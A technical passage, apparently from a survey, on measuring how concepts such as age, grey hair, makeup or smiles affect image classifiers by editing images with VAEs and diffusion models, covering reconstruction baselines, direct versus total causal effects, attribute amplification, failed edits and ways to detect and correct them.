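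Penzel and Denzler asked their image editor to change the brightness of the background and leave the animal alone, and it failed in two ways. In one picture, the animal changed but the background hardly did. In another, the background changed correctly but a different animal appeared. They switched to a simple formula that brightens or darkens pixels near the edges of the picture. At the strongest settings, the unbiased network still began to mistake some dogs for cats, perhaps because the darkening had reached the dogs. They conclude that a person should inspect the edited images before anyone interprets the scores.

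Some changes to other attributes are deliberate. Bjøru and colleagues, for example, use a causal model of the concepts to decide what else should change with an edit. Their method therefore estimates a different quantity from CaCE, and the second assumption applies only to changes outside the causal model.

Finally, the classifier has to respond to edited images as it would to photographs. Generated images can be blurred or contain faint regular patterns, and a classifier trained without such images may become less certain or favour one class. These errors can occur even if the concept is the only change a person can see.

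### Comparing with the reconstruction

An editor that encodes and decodes an image usually changes it even when no edit is requested. Goldwasser and Hooker show three faces for which encoding and decoding alone altered the profile, the eyes or the hair. A comparison between a photograph and its edited version includes the effect of these changes, so the reconstruction should be the baseline instead. *CASL* (2026), which tests ways of editing concepts inside a diffusion model, defines this baseline as the image after it goes through the same editing process with no change to the concept.

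The bicycle example shows how the original photograph can be a misleading baseline. Suppose decoding blurs every image, so that the classifier's score changes from 0.9 to 0.7 with a bicycle and from 0.1 to 0.3 without one. Photographs with cars have an average score of 0.82, which falls to 0.66 after encoding, removing the car and decoding. Photographs without cars average 0.18, which rises to 0.34 after encoding, adding a car and decoding. Both differences are 0.16, so the estimated effect of cars is 0.16, although the true effect is zero.

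The error comes from the correlation between cars and bicycles, which the edit was supposed to eliminate. Photographs with cars have high scores because of their bicycles, and blurring lowers high scores and raises low ones. The reconstructions also average 0.66 and 0.34, so comparing the edited images with the reconstructions gives the correct estimate of zero.

EncDec-CaCE is open to this error because it uses the original photograph as its baseline. Dec-CaCE avoids it by comparing two decoded images, which may be one reason it came closer to the true effects in the tests with coloured bars. The series by Penzel and Denzler also avoids much of the problem, because every version of a picture passes through the same editor. Reconstruction can cause a different problem in a search like Goldwasser and Hooker's, which checks the classifier's output on the decoded image. If reconstruction alone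 moves the output past the target, the search stops immediately and returns an image with no deliberate edit.

The error from using the original image cancels if reconstruction shifts every output by the same amount and the researcher adds the concept to as many images as they remove it from. The shifts then have opposite signs in the two halves of the average. The error does not cancel if the researcher only removes the concept, as in the method of Russo and colleagues. However, their inpainting fills only the removed region, so the rest of the photograph needs no reconstruction.

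The classifier still treats blurred images differently from photographs when the reconstruction is used for comparison. In the example, the true effect of a bicycle is 0.8, but the difference between decoded images with and without one is 0.4. Comparing with the original photographs would give 0.6, which happens to be closer. Comparing with the reconstruction still ranks the concepts correctly here, because the blur halves every effect, while comparing with the original adds a different error for each concept. The ranking can be wrong if the blur hides small objects such as earrings more than large ones such as hats. Researchers can look for this problem by reporting how much reconstruction alone changes the classifier's output.

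## Which other attributes should change with the concept

Even with a perfect image editor, a researcher who makes a young face older has to decide whether the hair should also turn grey. If the hair stays as it was, the change in the classifier's output is the direct effect of age, which comes from wrinkles and other signs of age that have no labels of their own. CaCE is a direct effect in this sense. If the hair changes as it would in an older person, the change in output is the total effect.

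A total effect requires a more detailed causal model. In the model that Goyal and colleagues use, one function produces all the concepts together. For a total effect, each concept needs its own equation, which computes its value from the concepts that cause it and from independent noise. Arrows from causes to effects form a causal graph, and the descendants of a concept are all those that one reaches by following the arrows from it. If the classifier adds up concept effects $b_j$, then

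$$\text{Total}(C_k) = b_k + \sum_{j \in \text{desc}(k)} b_j \left[ P(C_j=1 \mid do(C_k=1)) - P(C_j=1 \mid do(C_k=0)) \right]$$

The formula for ConExp looks similar, but its brackets include every difference in how often other concepts appear with $C_k$, whereas the brackets here include only the differences that $C_k$ causes.

Suppose half of the faces in a collection are old. Half of the old faces and none of the young ones have grey hair, and eyeglasses are unrelated to age or grey hair. The classifier's output rises by 0.4 for grey hair, 0.2 for eyeglasses and 0.1 for the other signs of age.

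| Concept | Direct effect | Total effect | ConExp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey hair | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.47 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Age | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

Eyeglasses rank above age by direct effect and below it by total effect. Both rankings come from interventions and are correct. ConExp equals the total effect for age, because in this example age causes all of the difference in hair colour. ConExp overstates the effect of grey hair, because dyeing a person's hair grey doesn't make them older.

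Parafita and Vitrià (2019), in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, argue that when one attribute is altered, the attributes that depend on it should change too. They criticise a method that altered one property of a face without changing what depended on it. Dash and colleagues give the example of a chest scan. Age may affect the relative sizes of the organs, so a scan altered to look older would be unrealistic if it kept a young person's organ proportions.

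### Abduction, action and prediction

Pearl's procedure for answering counterfactual questions has three steps, which Parafita and Vitrià explain with the example of a slippery floor. The neighbours run a sprinkler only outside the rainy season. On a summer day without rain, the sprinkler is on and the floor is wet and slippery. The counterfactual question is whether the floor would have been slippery with the sprinkler off. The first step, abduction, infers the background facts from what happened, including that no rain fell. The second, action, turns the sprinkler off regardless of the season. The third, prediction, recomputes everything that depends on the sprinkler and finds that the floor is dry. Without abduction, the answer would have to allow for the possibility of rain.

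ImageCFGen, the method that Dash and colleagues developed, applies these steps to a photograph $x$ with attribute labels $a$:

1. **Abduction.** An encoder $E$ turns the photograph and its labels into a code, which should contain everything about the picture that the labels leave out. The method also infers each attribute's noise, the part of its value that its causes don't explain.
2. **Action.** The researcher sets the chosen attribute to its new value and deletes the arrows that point to it, so its usual causes no longer influence it.
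3. **Prediction.** The method updates the attribute's descendants in causal order, using their equations and the noise from step 1. A generator $G$ then combines the original code with the new list of attributes, $a_c$, to make the counterfactual image.

In one line, this is

$$x_c = G(E(x, a), a_c)$$

The first test of the method used handwritten digits and a graph in which stroke thickness affects brightness. As the graph requires, thickening a digit also changed its brightness, while turning a 0 into a 4 changed neither thickness nor brightness.

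Dash and colleagues prove that the result is a true counterfactual if the encoder, generator and attribute equations match the process that produced the data, and if only one set of equations is compatible with the data and the graph together. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly for photographs. The researcher supplies the graph, and the method estimates the equations from the labels.

### An attractiveness classifier

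Dash and colleagues used ImageCFGen to study a classifier that predicts CelebA's "Attractive" label. They took 10,000 test images, changed hair colour and skin tone, and compared the classifier's decision on each edited face with its decision on the unedited reconstruction. Their measure of bias is

$$\text{bias} = P_{0 \to 1} - P_{1 \to 0}$$

where $P_{0 \to 1}$ is the share of faces that the edit turned from "unattractive" to "attractive", and $P_{1 \to 0}$ is the share that it turned the other way. The table gives their results, with a simple brightening of the whole image for comparison.

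| Change | Decisions that changed | Share of changes to "attractive" | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 70.4% | 0.041 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | 0.164 |
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | 0.018 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | 0.158 |
| Blond hair | 11.5% | 41.3% | −0.020 |
| Blond hair and pale skin | 15.5% | 73.8% | 0.073 |
| Brighter image | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.001 |

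Adding pale skin to a change of hair colour raised the bias by 0.09 to 0.14. These differences are approximate because Dash and colleagues left out faces that already had the attribute in question, so the rows may cover different faces. When they ranked individual attributes, pale skin did most to produce the prediction "attractive" and baldness did most to prevent it.

The bias is an average effect on a 0-or-1 decision, like the CaCE figures of Zablocki and colleagues, and is measured here on faces that lack the attribute. Dash and colleagues also give a proof that a classifier with zero bias is counterfactually fair, meaning that changing a sensitive attribute would not affect its output for any individual. But the proof relies on treating an average as if it applied to each person. Brightening the images changed 19.2% of the decisions, yet the bias was almost zero because the changes in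 the two directions cancelled out.

All the results in the table are direct effects, because the graph for these attributes has no arrows between them. In a separate analysis, Dash and colleagues added arrows from "Young" to grey hair, eyeglasses and a receding hairline. Making young faces old gave a bias of −0.136, and making old faces young gave 0.087, both of which are total effects. They did not repeat the edits with hair, eyeglasses and hairline held fixed, so their results don't show how much of the effect of age came through those attributes.

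They also retrained the classifier with a penalty for scoring a face and its counterfactual differently. For brown hair and pale skin, this reduced the bias from 0.154, in a slightly different measurement, to 0.012, and accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 82.3%.

Dash and colleagues describe ImageCFGen as a prototype unsuitable for deployment. Its reconstructions visibly differ from the original photographs. In a survey with 66 responses, people saw ten pairs of faces, each with one edit and one reconstruction, and correctly picked the edit 5.15 times on average, about the same as guessing. The edits therefore looked as natural as the reconstructions, but they could still have changed something besides the chosen attribute.

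### The same steps with diffusion models

*Causal-Adapter* (2026) carries out the three steps with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. The method leaves Stable Diffusion's weights unchanged and trains a smaller network to supply it with attribute values. For abduction, the method runs the denoising process backwards, from the photograph to the noise that would have produced it. It then changes the attribute, updates that attribute's descendants in the causal graph and generates a new image from the same noise. With a graph in which age and gender affect beards and baldness, making a man older can also make him bald.

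The causal graph is separate from the image generator, so a researcher can replace it without retraining the diffusion model. *Causal-Adapter* tests this on drawings of a pendulum, a light and the pendulum's shadow. When the light moved, the average error in the shadow's length was 0.235 with no graph, 0.104 with an incorrect graph and 0.051 with the correct one. The error in the shadow's position was 0.155 with no graph and 0.033 with either graph, so a researcher who checked only the position would not have noticed that one graph was wrong. Geometry determines the correct shadow, but no comparable law determines how often hair should turn grey when an editor makes people older.

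Editors that follow written instructions have no explicit causal graph, so their training data and the wording of the request determine what else changes. *Causal-Adapter* reports that one such editor, when instructed to make a man old, added eyeglasses under one description of the photograph but not under another. The researcher may therefore measure a direct effect for some images and part of a total effect for others.

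An explicit graph helps only if the generator can draw the changes that the graph requires. On a sample of CelebA faces, a separate classifier recognised the requested age in 72% of the edits by *Causal-Adapter*, compared with 34% to 62% for three general-purpose editors. For baldness, the figure was 40%, compared with 76% to 94% for the other three. If age affects a classifier partly through baldness, failed baldness edits will make the total effect of age look too small.

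Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, also run a diffusion model backwards, but they add a second code for high-level features of the face, which helps to preserve the person's identity. In their graph, smiling causes the mouth to open. They simplify this relationship by giving both labels the same value, so every added smile comes with an open mouth. An effect estimated from these images would apply only to open-mouthed smiles. Rasal and colleagues also give the generator labels for gender, lipstick, baldness and hats, and hold these fixed to prevent accidental changes.

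### One photograph and four versions of it

Bjøru and colleagues measure effects by the probability of sufficiency. For adding a concept $C$, this is

$$P(\hat{y}_{do(C=1)} = 1 \mid C = 0, \hat{y} = 0)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the classifier's decision. Among images that lack the concept and get the decision 0, it is the probability that adding the concept would change the decision to 1. Unlike CaCE, it ignores changes in the opposite direction, so opposing effects don't cancel out.

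One of their examples answers the question about age and grey hair for a single photograph. A classifier correctly labels a woman as young. In the graph, age affects grey hair and eyeglasses, so there are four possible versions of her as an older woman:

| Older version of the woman | Classifier's decision |
|---|---|
| No grey hair or eyeglasses | Young |
| Grey hair | Old |
| Eyeglasses | Old |
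| Grey hair and eyeglasses | Old |

To calculate the probability of sufficiency, Bjøru and colleagues weight each version by how likely it is:

$$\sum_{d} P(D = d \mid do(\text{old}), \text{photograph}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{decision on version } d \text{ is "old"}]$$

$D$ stands for the descendants (grey hair and eyeglasses). The last factor means that only the versions called old count. The result is 0.121, the probability that the woman would have grey hair, eyeglasses or both if she were old. If the concepts are independent, only the first version counts and the result is 0.

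Adding eyeglasses alone to people this classifier had classified as young changed only 0.2% of its decisions, while making their hair grey changed 31.8%. But eyeglasses did change the decision about the woman after the editor had made her look older. Because concepts can interact like this, adding up separate direct effects does not always give the total effect.

Across all the young people whom the classifier called young, the choice of model mattered much less. The probability that making them old would change the decision was 0.972 with the full causal model and 0.966 with independent concepts. The other signs of age were nearly always enough to change the decision, so grey hair and eyeglasses added little.

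### Three estimates for makeup

For a second classifier, which predicts attractiveness, Bjøru and colleagues calculated the effect of adding makeup to young women who wore none and whom the classifier had labeled unattractive. In their graph, makeup can make a nose look pointy and eyebrows look arched.

| Probability of changing to "attractive" | What the calculation assumes |
|---|---|
| 0.353 | Makeup changes no other labelled attribute |
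| 0.401 to 0.442 | The graph is correct, and the equations can be any that fit the data |
| 0.410 | The graph is correct, and so are the equations that the researchers chose |

The first row is the direct effect. The higher figures include the changes to the nose and eyebrows, and the nose probably accounts for most of the increase. Among young women without a pointy nose, the probability that adding one changed the decision was 0.350, compared with 0.034 for adding arched eyebrows.

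The second row is a range because the data don't determine what would happen to a particular person. Suppose that 20% of young people and 50% of old people wear eyeglasses, and that age causes the difference. These figures are consistent with different probabilities that a young person without eyeglasses would wear them when old. If nobody gives them up, the people who start wearing them make up 30% of the population, so the probability is 30/80, or 37.5%. If everyone who wears them when young gives them up, the people who start make up 50% of the population, so the probability is 50/80, or 62.5%.

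In both accounts, making everyone old raises the share with eyeglasses from 20% to 50%, so the average effect is the same. The probability of sufficiency has a range of possible values because it concerns people selected by how they look now and what the classifier currently decides about them. Calculating a total effect averaged over all images requires the graph and the frequencies in the data, but not the exact equations.

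To get a single number, Bjøru and colleagues rule out equations they consider implausible. Grey hair, for example, depends on gender and age in their graph, so 16 rules could determine whether a person has it. They exclude any rule that gives someone grey hair when young but not when old, and keep five rules that fit the data. In the resulting model, 77.4% of people would never have grey hair, 15.1% would have it only if they were old men, and 7.1% would have it if they were old, whatever their gender. The remaining 0.4% follow the other two rules. Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that these proportions reflect how rare grey hair is among the celebrities in CelebA, and that a model of the general population would need different ones.

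The range for makeup is narrow, but they warn that a range can extend from 0 to 1 when the observed combination of attributes is rare. Two models that fit the data equally well could then lead to opposite explanations of the same decision, each with complete certainty.

### Where the arrows come from

The range from 0.401 to 0.442 doesn't include uncertainty about the graph, because every model in it uses the same arrows. If makeup didn't affect how noses and eyebrows look, the correct figure would be 0.353, which is outside the range. Makeup can change the apparent shape of a nose, but the correlation between makeup and pointy noses could also arise without an arrow between them, if noses look pointier in professionally lit portraits and women wear more makeup in those portraits.

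Bjøru and colleagues built their graphs by testing which attributes are correlated and asking a language model which way each arrow should point. They also chose to treat age and gender as independent, because they attribute the correlation between them to how the photographs were selected, and to treat smiling and having a big nose as independent once other attributes are taken into account. They doubt that gender directly causes people to smile, but they kept an arrow from gender to smiling because society may expect women to smile more, which would be an indirect effect. They acknowledge that the selection of photographs could also explain this correlation, in which case the arrow should be removed.

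Dash and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the same arrow. They called an earlier causal graph in which gender affected smiling and narrow eyes "a problematic construct", and declined to make counterfactuals for gender.

Including an arrow from being female to smiling changes the estimated effect. Suppose that smiling raises a classifier's output by 0.3 and that women in the collection smile 20 percentage points more often than men. With the arrow, the total effect of being female includes 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 from smiling. If women smile more often in the collection only because photographers preferred pictures of smiling women, that 0.06 is confounding, and smiling would add the same amount to ConExp. A wrong arrow can therefore give an interventional estimate the same error as an observational one.

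More photographs from the same source would not show whether the correlation came from social expectations or from photographers' choices, since it would appear in either case. *Causal-Adapter* can learn a graph from data, and on the pendulum drawings it recovered more of the true arrows than competing methods. But those drawings come from a simulation with four variables and no photographer selecting the images.

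Bjøru and colleagues argue that an explicit graph at least makes such assumptions easier to find and correct. A reader can object to an arrow from gender to smiling, but if an image generator has learned to add smiles to women, that assumption isn't written down anywhere. They also warn that a graph learned from the classifier's own training data may contain the same spurious correlations as the classifier, which would make those correlations harder to detect.

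### The case for holding everything else fixed

If the question is what the classifier uses, the other attributes should stay fixed when the concept changes. Consider a classifier that responds only to grey hair. Age has a total effect on its output because older people more often have grey hair, but training the classifier to ignore wrinkles would achieve nothing. The direct effects are zero for age and positive for grey hair, so they show an engineer which attribute to address. They also don't depend on the direction of the causal arrows between attributes.

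A total effect can change even when the classifier stays the same. In the example with grey hair, eyeglasses and age, if half of the people with grey hair began to dye it, the total effect of age would fall from 0.3 to 0.2, the same as that of eyeglasses.

Bjøru and colleagues prefer total effects because a direct effect depends on which concepts the researcher has labelled. If age is the only labelled concept, its direct effect includes grey hair, eyeglasses and wrinkles. Labelling hair and eyeglasses removes them from the direct effect. If the researcher labelled every visible sign of age and held them all fixed, the editor would have nothing left to change, and the direct effect of age would be zero. The total effect is the same in all three cases.

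This is a serious objection for broad concepts such as age, so a direct effect is incomplete without a list of the attributes held fixed. It matters less for concepts such as eyeglasses, which occupy their own part of the image. The total effect stays constant only if the graph is right each time. Bjøru and colleagues note that a generator trained with age as its only label may learn to add grey hair to older faces because the two occur together in the photographs, whether or not one causes the other.

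Total effects are better for studying how a classifier affects people. If an older job applicant gets a worse score because of grey hair, that disadvantage still comes with age, and an edit that kept the hair brown would hide it. Holding attributes fixed can also produce combinations the classifier has never seen, such as the old chest with young organs, and its output on those may reveal little about how it treats real patients.

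A researcher can often serve both purposes by reporting the classifier's output for every combination of the attributes in question, as in the table of the older woman. The decisions in that table don't depend on the causal graph, which the researcher needs only for the weights. Anyone who thinks a woman like her would have more than a 12% chance of grey hair or eyeglasses in old age can change the weights without running the classifier again.

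## Unintended changes in edited images and how to detect them

A causal graph determines which attributes an edit should change, but an image generator may change others as well. If the classifier adds up concept effects $b_j$ and every requested edit succeeds, the expected estimate for concept $C_k$ is

$$\hat{\tau}_k = b_k + \sum_{j \neq k} b_j\, m_{jk}$$

Here $m_{jk}$ is the net unintended change in $C_j$. It is the share of edits that move $C_j$ in the same direction as $C_k$, minus the share that move it in the opposite direction. The formula for ConExp has the same form, with differences in frequency in place of $m_{jk}$.

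In the three-concept example, B ranks above C whenever the net change in A exceeds 0.4. The editor described earlier adds A in half of its edits, which exceeds this limit and gives B an estimate of 0.35.

### Why generators reproduce correlations

A conditional generator learns to produce images like the training images that carry a given label. Suppose a generator receives only the label for B and learns from the collection in which A accompanies B. If it works as designed, it puts A in 90% of the images it generates with B and in 10% of those without. The net change in A is 0.8, so the estimate for B is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, which equals B's ConExp. Editing a photograph usually gives a better estimate, because the code or noise inferred from the photograph preserves much of the original, including some information about A.

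Labelling A as well helps only under certain conditions. In *CoInD*, Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) trained diffusion models on coloured digits and requested images with particular pairs of digit and colour. They either gave the model both labels together or combined its predictions for the digit alone and the colour alone. The table shows how often the image had the right digit and colour. Its last row covers only pairs missing from the training images.

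| Training images | Both labels together | Separate predictions combined |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equally common | 99.98% | 98.15% |
| All pairs, some more common | 99.98% | 86.10% |
| Some pairs missing | 33.14% | 7.40% |

Correlation alone did not cause errors when the model received both labels. The errors came from predictions that used one label at a time and from label combinations missing from the training data. *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) also found that diffusion models reproduce spurious dependencies from their training data. A researcher can therefore hold an attribute fixed by giving its label to the generator, provided that the training data contain every combination, but an unlabeled attribute will change along with the attributes it is correlated with.

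Gaudi and colleagues also trained a model on CelebA without any pictures of smiling men. When they requested a smiling man, a standard diffusion model produced one only 2.51% of the time. When they strengthened the smile in the standard models, the faces also acquired long hair and earrings. Estimating the effect of smiling from such images would therefore include the effects of long hair and earrings.

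### Attribute amplification

Raising the guidance scale, as Penzel and Denzler did step by step, can also alter attributes that should stay the same. An editor that works from labels is given a new value for the edited attribute and the original values for all the others, and guidance exaggerates all of them. For example, when the edit is to make a man smile, a higher scale makes the smile broader and also makes the man look more typically male. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* calls this attribute amplification.

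The proposed solution is to divide the labels into two groups. One contains the edited attribute and its descendants in the causal graph, and the other contains the attributes to keep. Each group has its own scale:

$$\bar{e} = e(z_t, \varnothing) + s_{\text{edit}}\left[e(z_t, c_{\text{edit}}) - e(z_t, \varnothing)\right] + s_{\text{keep}}\left[e(z_t, c_{\text{keep}}) - e(z_t, \varnothing)\right]$$

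As before, $e$ is the predicted noise, $z_t$ the partly cleaned image and $\varnothing$ an empty instruction. The list $c_{\text{edit}}$ blanks out the labels that should be kept, and $c_{\text{keep}}$ blanks out the others. The method changes only how a trained model generates images, and each step requires three predictions instead of two.

The main test used 1,000 faces from CelebA-HQ and the labels Smiling, Male and Young. After each edit, a separate classifier scored each attribute. The measure was the probability that a random face that should have the attribute scores higher than a random face that should not. The table shows the change in this probability, in percentage points, relative to a scale of 1. The single-scale version used 3.0 for every attribute, while the factored version used 3.0 for the edited attribute and 1.2 for the others.

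| Edited attribute | Guidance | Smiling | Male | Young |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | Single scale | +12.3 | +3.0 | +11.7 |
| Smiling | Factored | +13.1 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Male | Single scale | +11.6 | +7.4 | +10.4 |
| Male | Factored | +0.8 | +7.9 | −3.9 |
| Young | Single scale | +11.0 | +4.2 | +15.4 |
| Young | Factored | −0.8 | −5.7 | +25.3 |

With a single guidance scale, editing smiles made age easier to recognise by almost as much as smiling itself. Factored guidance removed most of this amplification and strengthened the intended edits, but the untouched attributes sometimes became weaker. For example, editing age made gender harder to recognise by 5.7 points.

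Amplification pushes each attribute further towards the value it already has, so it biases an effect estimate differently from an added attribute. In the three-concept example, suppose guidance exaggerates A, or its absence, enough to move the output by 0.1. Of the images without B, 10% have A, so when B is added to them, the exaggeration shifts the output by 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.08 on average. Removing B from the images that have it causes the same error in the estimate. Amplification therefore lowers the estimate for B from 0.1 to 0.02, whereas confounding raised it.

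A researcher using a single scale can avoid this error by comparing the edited image with a reconstruction made at the same scale, since both exaggerate A equally. Comparing it with an unguided reconstruction or the original photograph would not avoid the error.

Guidance can also add features that have no label. In one example, using a high guidance scale to make a person smile also made them look older and gave them glasses. The model had no label for glasses, so they probably came with the exaggerated signs of age. In breast scans, editing tissue density also increased the number of visible circular skin markers. A classifier that relied on those markers would then appear to respond to density. Factored guidance left the markers unchanged, but only because the model had a label for them.

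### Edits that fail on rare combinations

An editor may also fail to make a requested change if the result would be rare in its training data. Oueslati and colleagues requested beards on women in CelebA and used a separate classifier to check for them. The flip rate, the share of cases in which the classifier detected the change, was only 1.27% for their own editor, which contains a layer of named concepts. It was 74.83% for a baseline steered by a classifier's gradient, but the facial hair looked pasted on. Both editors succeeded at least 97% of the time in the main tests.

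In some of the failures, the editor may have changed something else in the photograph. Oueslati and colleagues describe the failures as refusals that respect the correlations in the data, but the average pixel difference was 0.0182, compared with 0.0156 in the main tests. In their illustration, the editor's output is labeled as bearded and not female, although according to the caption the editor preserved the woman's gender.

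Such failures distort an effect estimate further when they are concentrated in one group. Suppose a beard lowers a classifier's score for "woman" by 0.6 on women and 0.1 on men, and half of the beardless faces are women, so the average drop should be 0.35. An editor that succeeds on 95% of the men and 1.27% of the women, and otherwise changes nothing, gives an estimate of 0.05. Discarding the failed edits raises the estimate to only 0.11, because nearly all the remaining faces are men. The baseline would recover about three quarters of the effect on women, but its estimate would also include the classifier's response to the artefacts.

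In *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) trained models on 54,000 drawings of coloured shapes and gradually removed images with a particular concept. The models' ability to draw the concept on request declined slowly until the concept appeared in about 1% of the images, then fell sharply. A subset of CelebA with labels for gender and hats showed a similar pattern. In a further test, every blue shape at the back of a drawing was a circle and every circle at the back was blue. Written requests could not separate the two concepts. Adding a vector to the model's internal representation of the request worked moderately well, but finding that vector required example images of the missing combination.

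Preventing unintended changes can make failed edits more common. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, edited smiles with a VAE that describes a face with 42 groups of latent variables. Inferring all 42 groups from the original photograph kept the face close to it, but a classifier's F1 score for the requested smile (where 1 is perfect) was only 0.848. Inferring only 8 groups raised the score to 0.933, but it also raised the distance between a photograph and its reconstruction from 3.7 to 20.9.

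### What the checks can detect

The table applies four common checks to an editor that adds and removes B. Each row describes a different fault.

| Fault | Score B | Score other labelled attributes | Reverse the edit | Rate realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the image unchanged | Detected | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Adds and removes A along with B | Missed | Detected | Missed | Missed |
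| Turns the face into a different person | Missed | Often missed | Detected | Missed |
| Adds and removes realistic glare, which has no label, along with B | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

#### Testing the estimate

Goyal and colleagues propose two checks for a VAE, a positive-effect test on the class label and a null-effect test on a meaningless mark, but both apply to the final estimate rather than to the images. The positive-effect result on coloured digits was about 76% of the maximum. The maximum is about 0.2 because the measure averages the change in probability over ten classes, and a complete switch from one digit to another changes two of the probabilities by 1. The positive-effect test can reveal an editor that changes too little, but only for the edit being tested. An editor could change digits well and still fail to add beards to images of women. An editor that adds other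 useful evidence for the class would also pass.

A researcher could make the null-effect test harder by correlating the mark with a concept that the classifier uses:

1. Train the classifier on images without the mark.
2. Paste the mark directly onto test images to confirm that the classifier ignores it.
3. Train the editor on a copy of the collection in which the mark appears on 90% of the images with A and 10% of the rest.
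4. Use the editor to add and remove the mark, and estimate its effect.

Any effect well above zero would then show that the editor changes A, or something else the classifier uses, along with the mark. If the editor passes, the result would apply only to that mark, and real concepts such as lipstick may be harder to separate from the features that usually appear with them.

#### Scoring every attribute

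Scoring all the labelled attributes before and after each edit measures the net changes $m_{jk}$ directly. Monteiro and colleagues show why attributes other than the requested one need scoring too. They trained VAEs on digits whose hue was either random or closely tied to the digit, then changed the digit and tried to keep the hue. One model produced the requested digit 97.2% of the time after training on random hues and 94.7% after training on tied hues, but its average error in hue rose from 1.5% to 14.2% of the full range.

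The scores depend on the accuracy of the classifiers or people who produce them. If a scoring classifier detects A in 90% of the faces that have it and wrongly detects it in 10% of the others, a true net change of 0.5 will appear as 0.4. Scoring classifiers may also learn the same correlations as the editor. For example, a lipstick classifier that relies on other makeup could score an edit as successful when it added that makeup but no lipstick. In the experiment with digits, training the scoring classifier on correlated data reduced its accuracy from 99.2% to 90.7%, although the ranking of the editing models hardly changed.

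People can also report changes that have no label if the researcher asks them what differs between two images instead of giving them a fixed list. A vision-language model can do the same, as in the system by Zablocki and colleagues. Both people and models may miss a small change that affects the classifier's output.

#### Reversing and reordering edits

To test reversibility, a researcher adds a concept, removes it and compares the result with the original image. This detects lost information, such as the shape of a nose that the editor cannot restore. For smiles, the average pixel error after reversal was 0.113 without extra guidance, 0.263 with a single guidance scale of 3.0 and 0.177 with factored guidance.

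But *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a model that always returns the original image gets a perfect score for reversibility. It also scores perfectly on composition, which requires an image to stay the same when no attribute changes. An editor that consistently adds and removes A along with B can also reverse its edits perfectly, even though the estimated effect of B is then 0.6 instead of 0.1.

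*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests comparing edits made one after another with the same edits made at once, which can detect some of the faults that reversal misses. Take an image with neither A nor B, and suppose that adding B also adds A. Setting A to absent and then adding B produces an image with both concepts, while adding B and then removing A produces an image that lacks A. The different results reveal the fault, but the researcher has to know about A to request an edit to it.

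#### Judging realism

Realism ratings detect blur, distorted faces and beards that look pasted on. One automated measure is the share of images in which a face detector finds no face. This share was 2.4% for the editor by Oueslati and colleagues and 3.8% for the baseline. Another common measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and lower values are better.

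A realism measure that compares edited images with the whole collection may give a better score to an edit that makes an unintended change. If A usually accompanies B, an image with both looks more typical than the requested image with B alone. Gaudi and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing their generated images of smiling men with real images of smiling men kept out of training. This requires real examples of the rare combination, which a researcher may not have.

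### Correcting the estimate

If the researcher has scored the other attributes, the estimate can account for their changes. One approach is to fit a regression to the edited pairs:

$$d_i = b_k + \sum_{j \neq k} b_j\, \Delta_{ij} + \text{error}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference in output for pair $i$, and $\Delta_{ij}$ is the difference in attribute $j$, measured in the same direction. In the three-concept example, suppose half of the edits for B also switch A. The average difference in output is 0.6 for the pairs in which A changed and 0.1 for the others. The regression therefore returns 0.1 for B instead of 0.35, the average over all pairs.

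The correction needs some edits that leave A unchanged, which is another form of the overlap condition. It also needs accurate scores. If the scoring is wrong about A in 10% of pairs, a tenth of the pairs that seem clean will include a change in A, and their average difference will be 0.15. The clean edits may also come from unusual images. For example, an editor cannot add A to a face that already has it, so many clean edits may be of faces with A, and B could have a different effect for those faces.

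Another approach uses only averages. Suppose that editing B changes A in a net half of the images, and editing A does the same to B. The estimates satisfy

$$\hat{\tau}_A = b_A + 0.5\, b_B = 0.55, \qquad \hat{\tau}_B = 0.5\, b_A + b_B = 0.35$$

and solving the two equations gives the true effects, 0.5 and 0.1. A failed edit can enter the same equations as a success rate below 1. The method assumes that effects add up, and it has no solution if each edit always brings the other with it.

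Neither correction can remove the effect of an attribute that nobody scored. To estimate a total effect, the researcher should correct only for changes that are not consequences of the edited concept in the causal graph.

### Rebalancing the generator

A generator trained on images in which concepts are independent has no correlation between them to learn. Monteiro and colleagues approximated this by resampling their training images so that digit and hue became nearly independent. When some combinations were missing, resampling reduced the model's average error in hue from 14.2% to 7.5%. Including 1% of images with random hues reduced the error more, to 3.9% without resampling and 3.1% with it. Collecting a few examples of the rare combinations may therefore help more than resampling the existing images.

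Gaudi and colleagues instead train the model with a penalty for any difference between its prediction from two labels together and the combination of its predictions from each label alone. On coloured digits, this raised the success rate of combined predictions from 86.1% to 99.95% when digit-colour pairs were unequally common in training, and from 7.4% to 52.4% when some pairs were missing. On CelebA, requests for smiling men still succeeded only 8.6% of the time, but strengthening the smile no longer changed gender-related features. The penalty assumes that the attributes are independent outside the training set, so it is unsuitable for pairs such as smiles and raised cheeks.

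Dance, Orbanz and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations*, rebalance the generated images themselves. In their test on CelebA, hair colour was correlated with sex, and they wanted images of each sex with the hair colours of the whole collection. Flow matching trains a network to move one distribution of images gradually into another. Their flow starts from real images of one sex and ends at the distribution

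$$P_a(I) = \sum_x P(I \mid \text{sex}=a, \text{hair}=x)\, P(\text{hair}=x)$$

When the flow starts from real photographs, its network has to learn only how to change hair colour, not how to draw a face. This flow reduced the distance to the target distribution by 52% for one sex and 41% for the other. A flow that started from random noise ended further from the target than the unedited photographs were.

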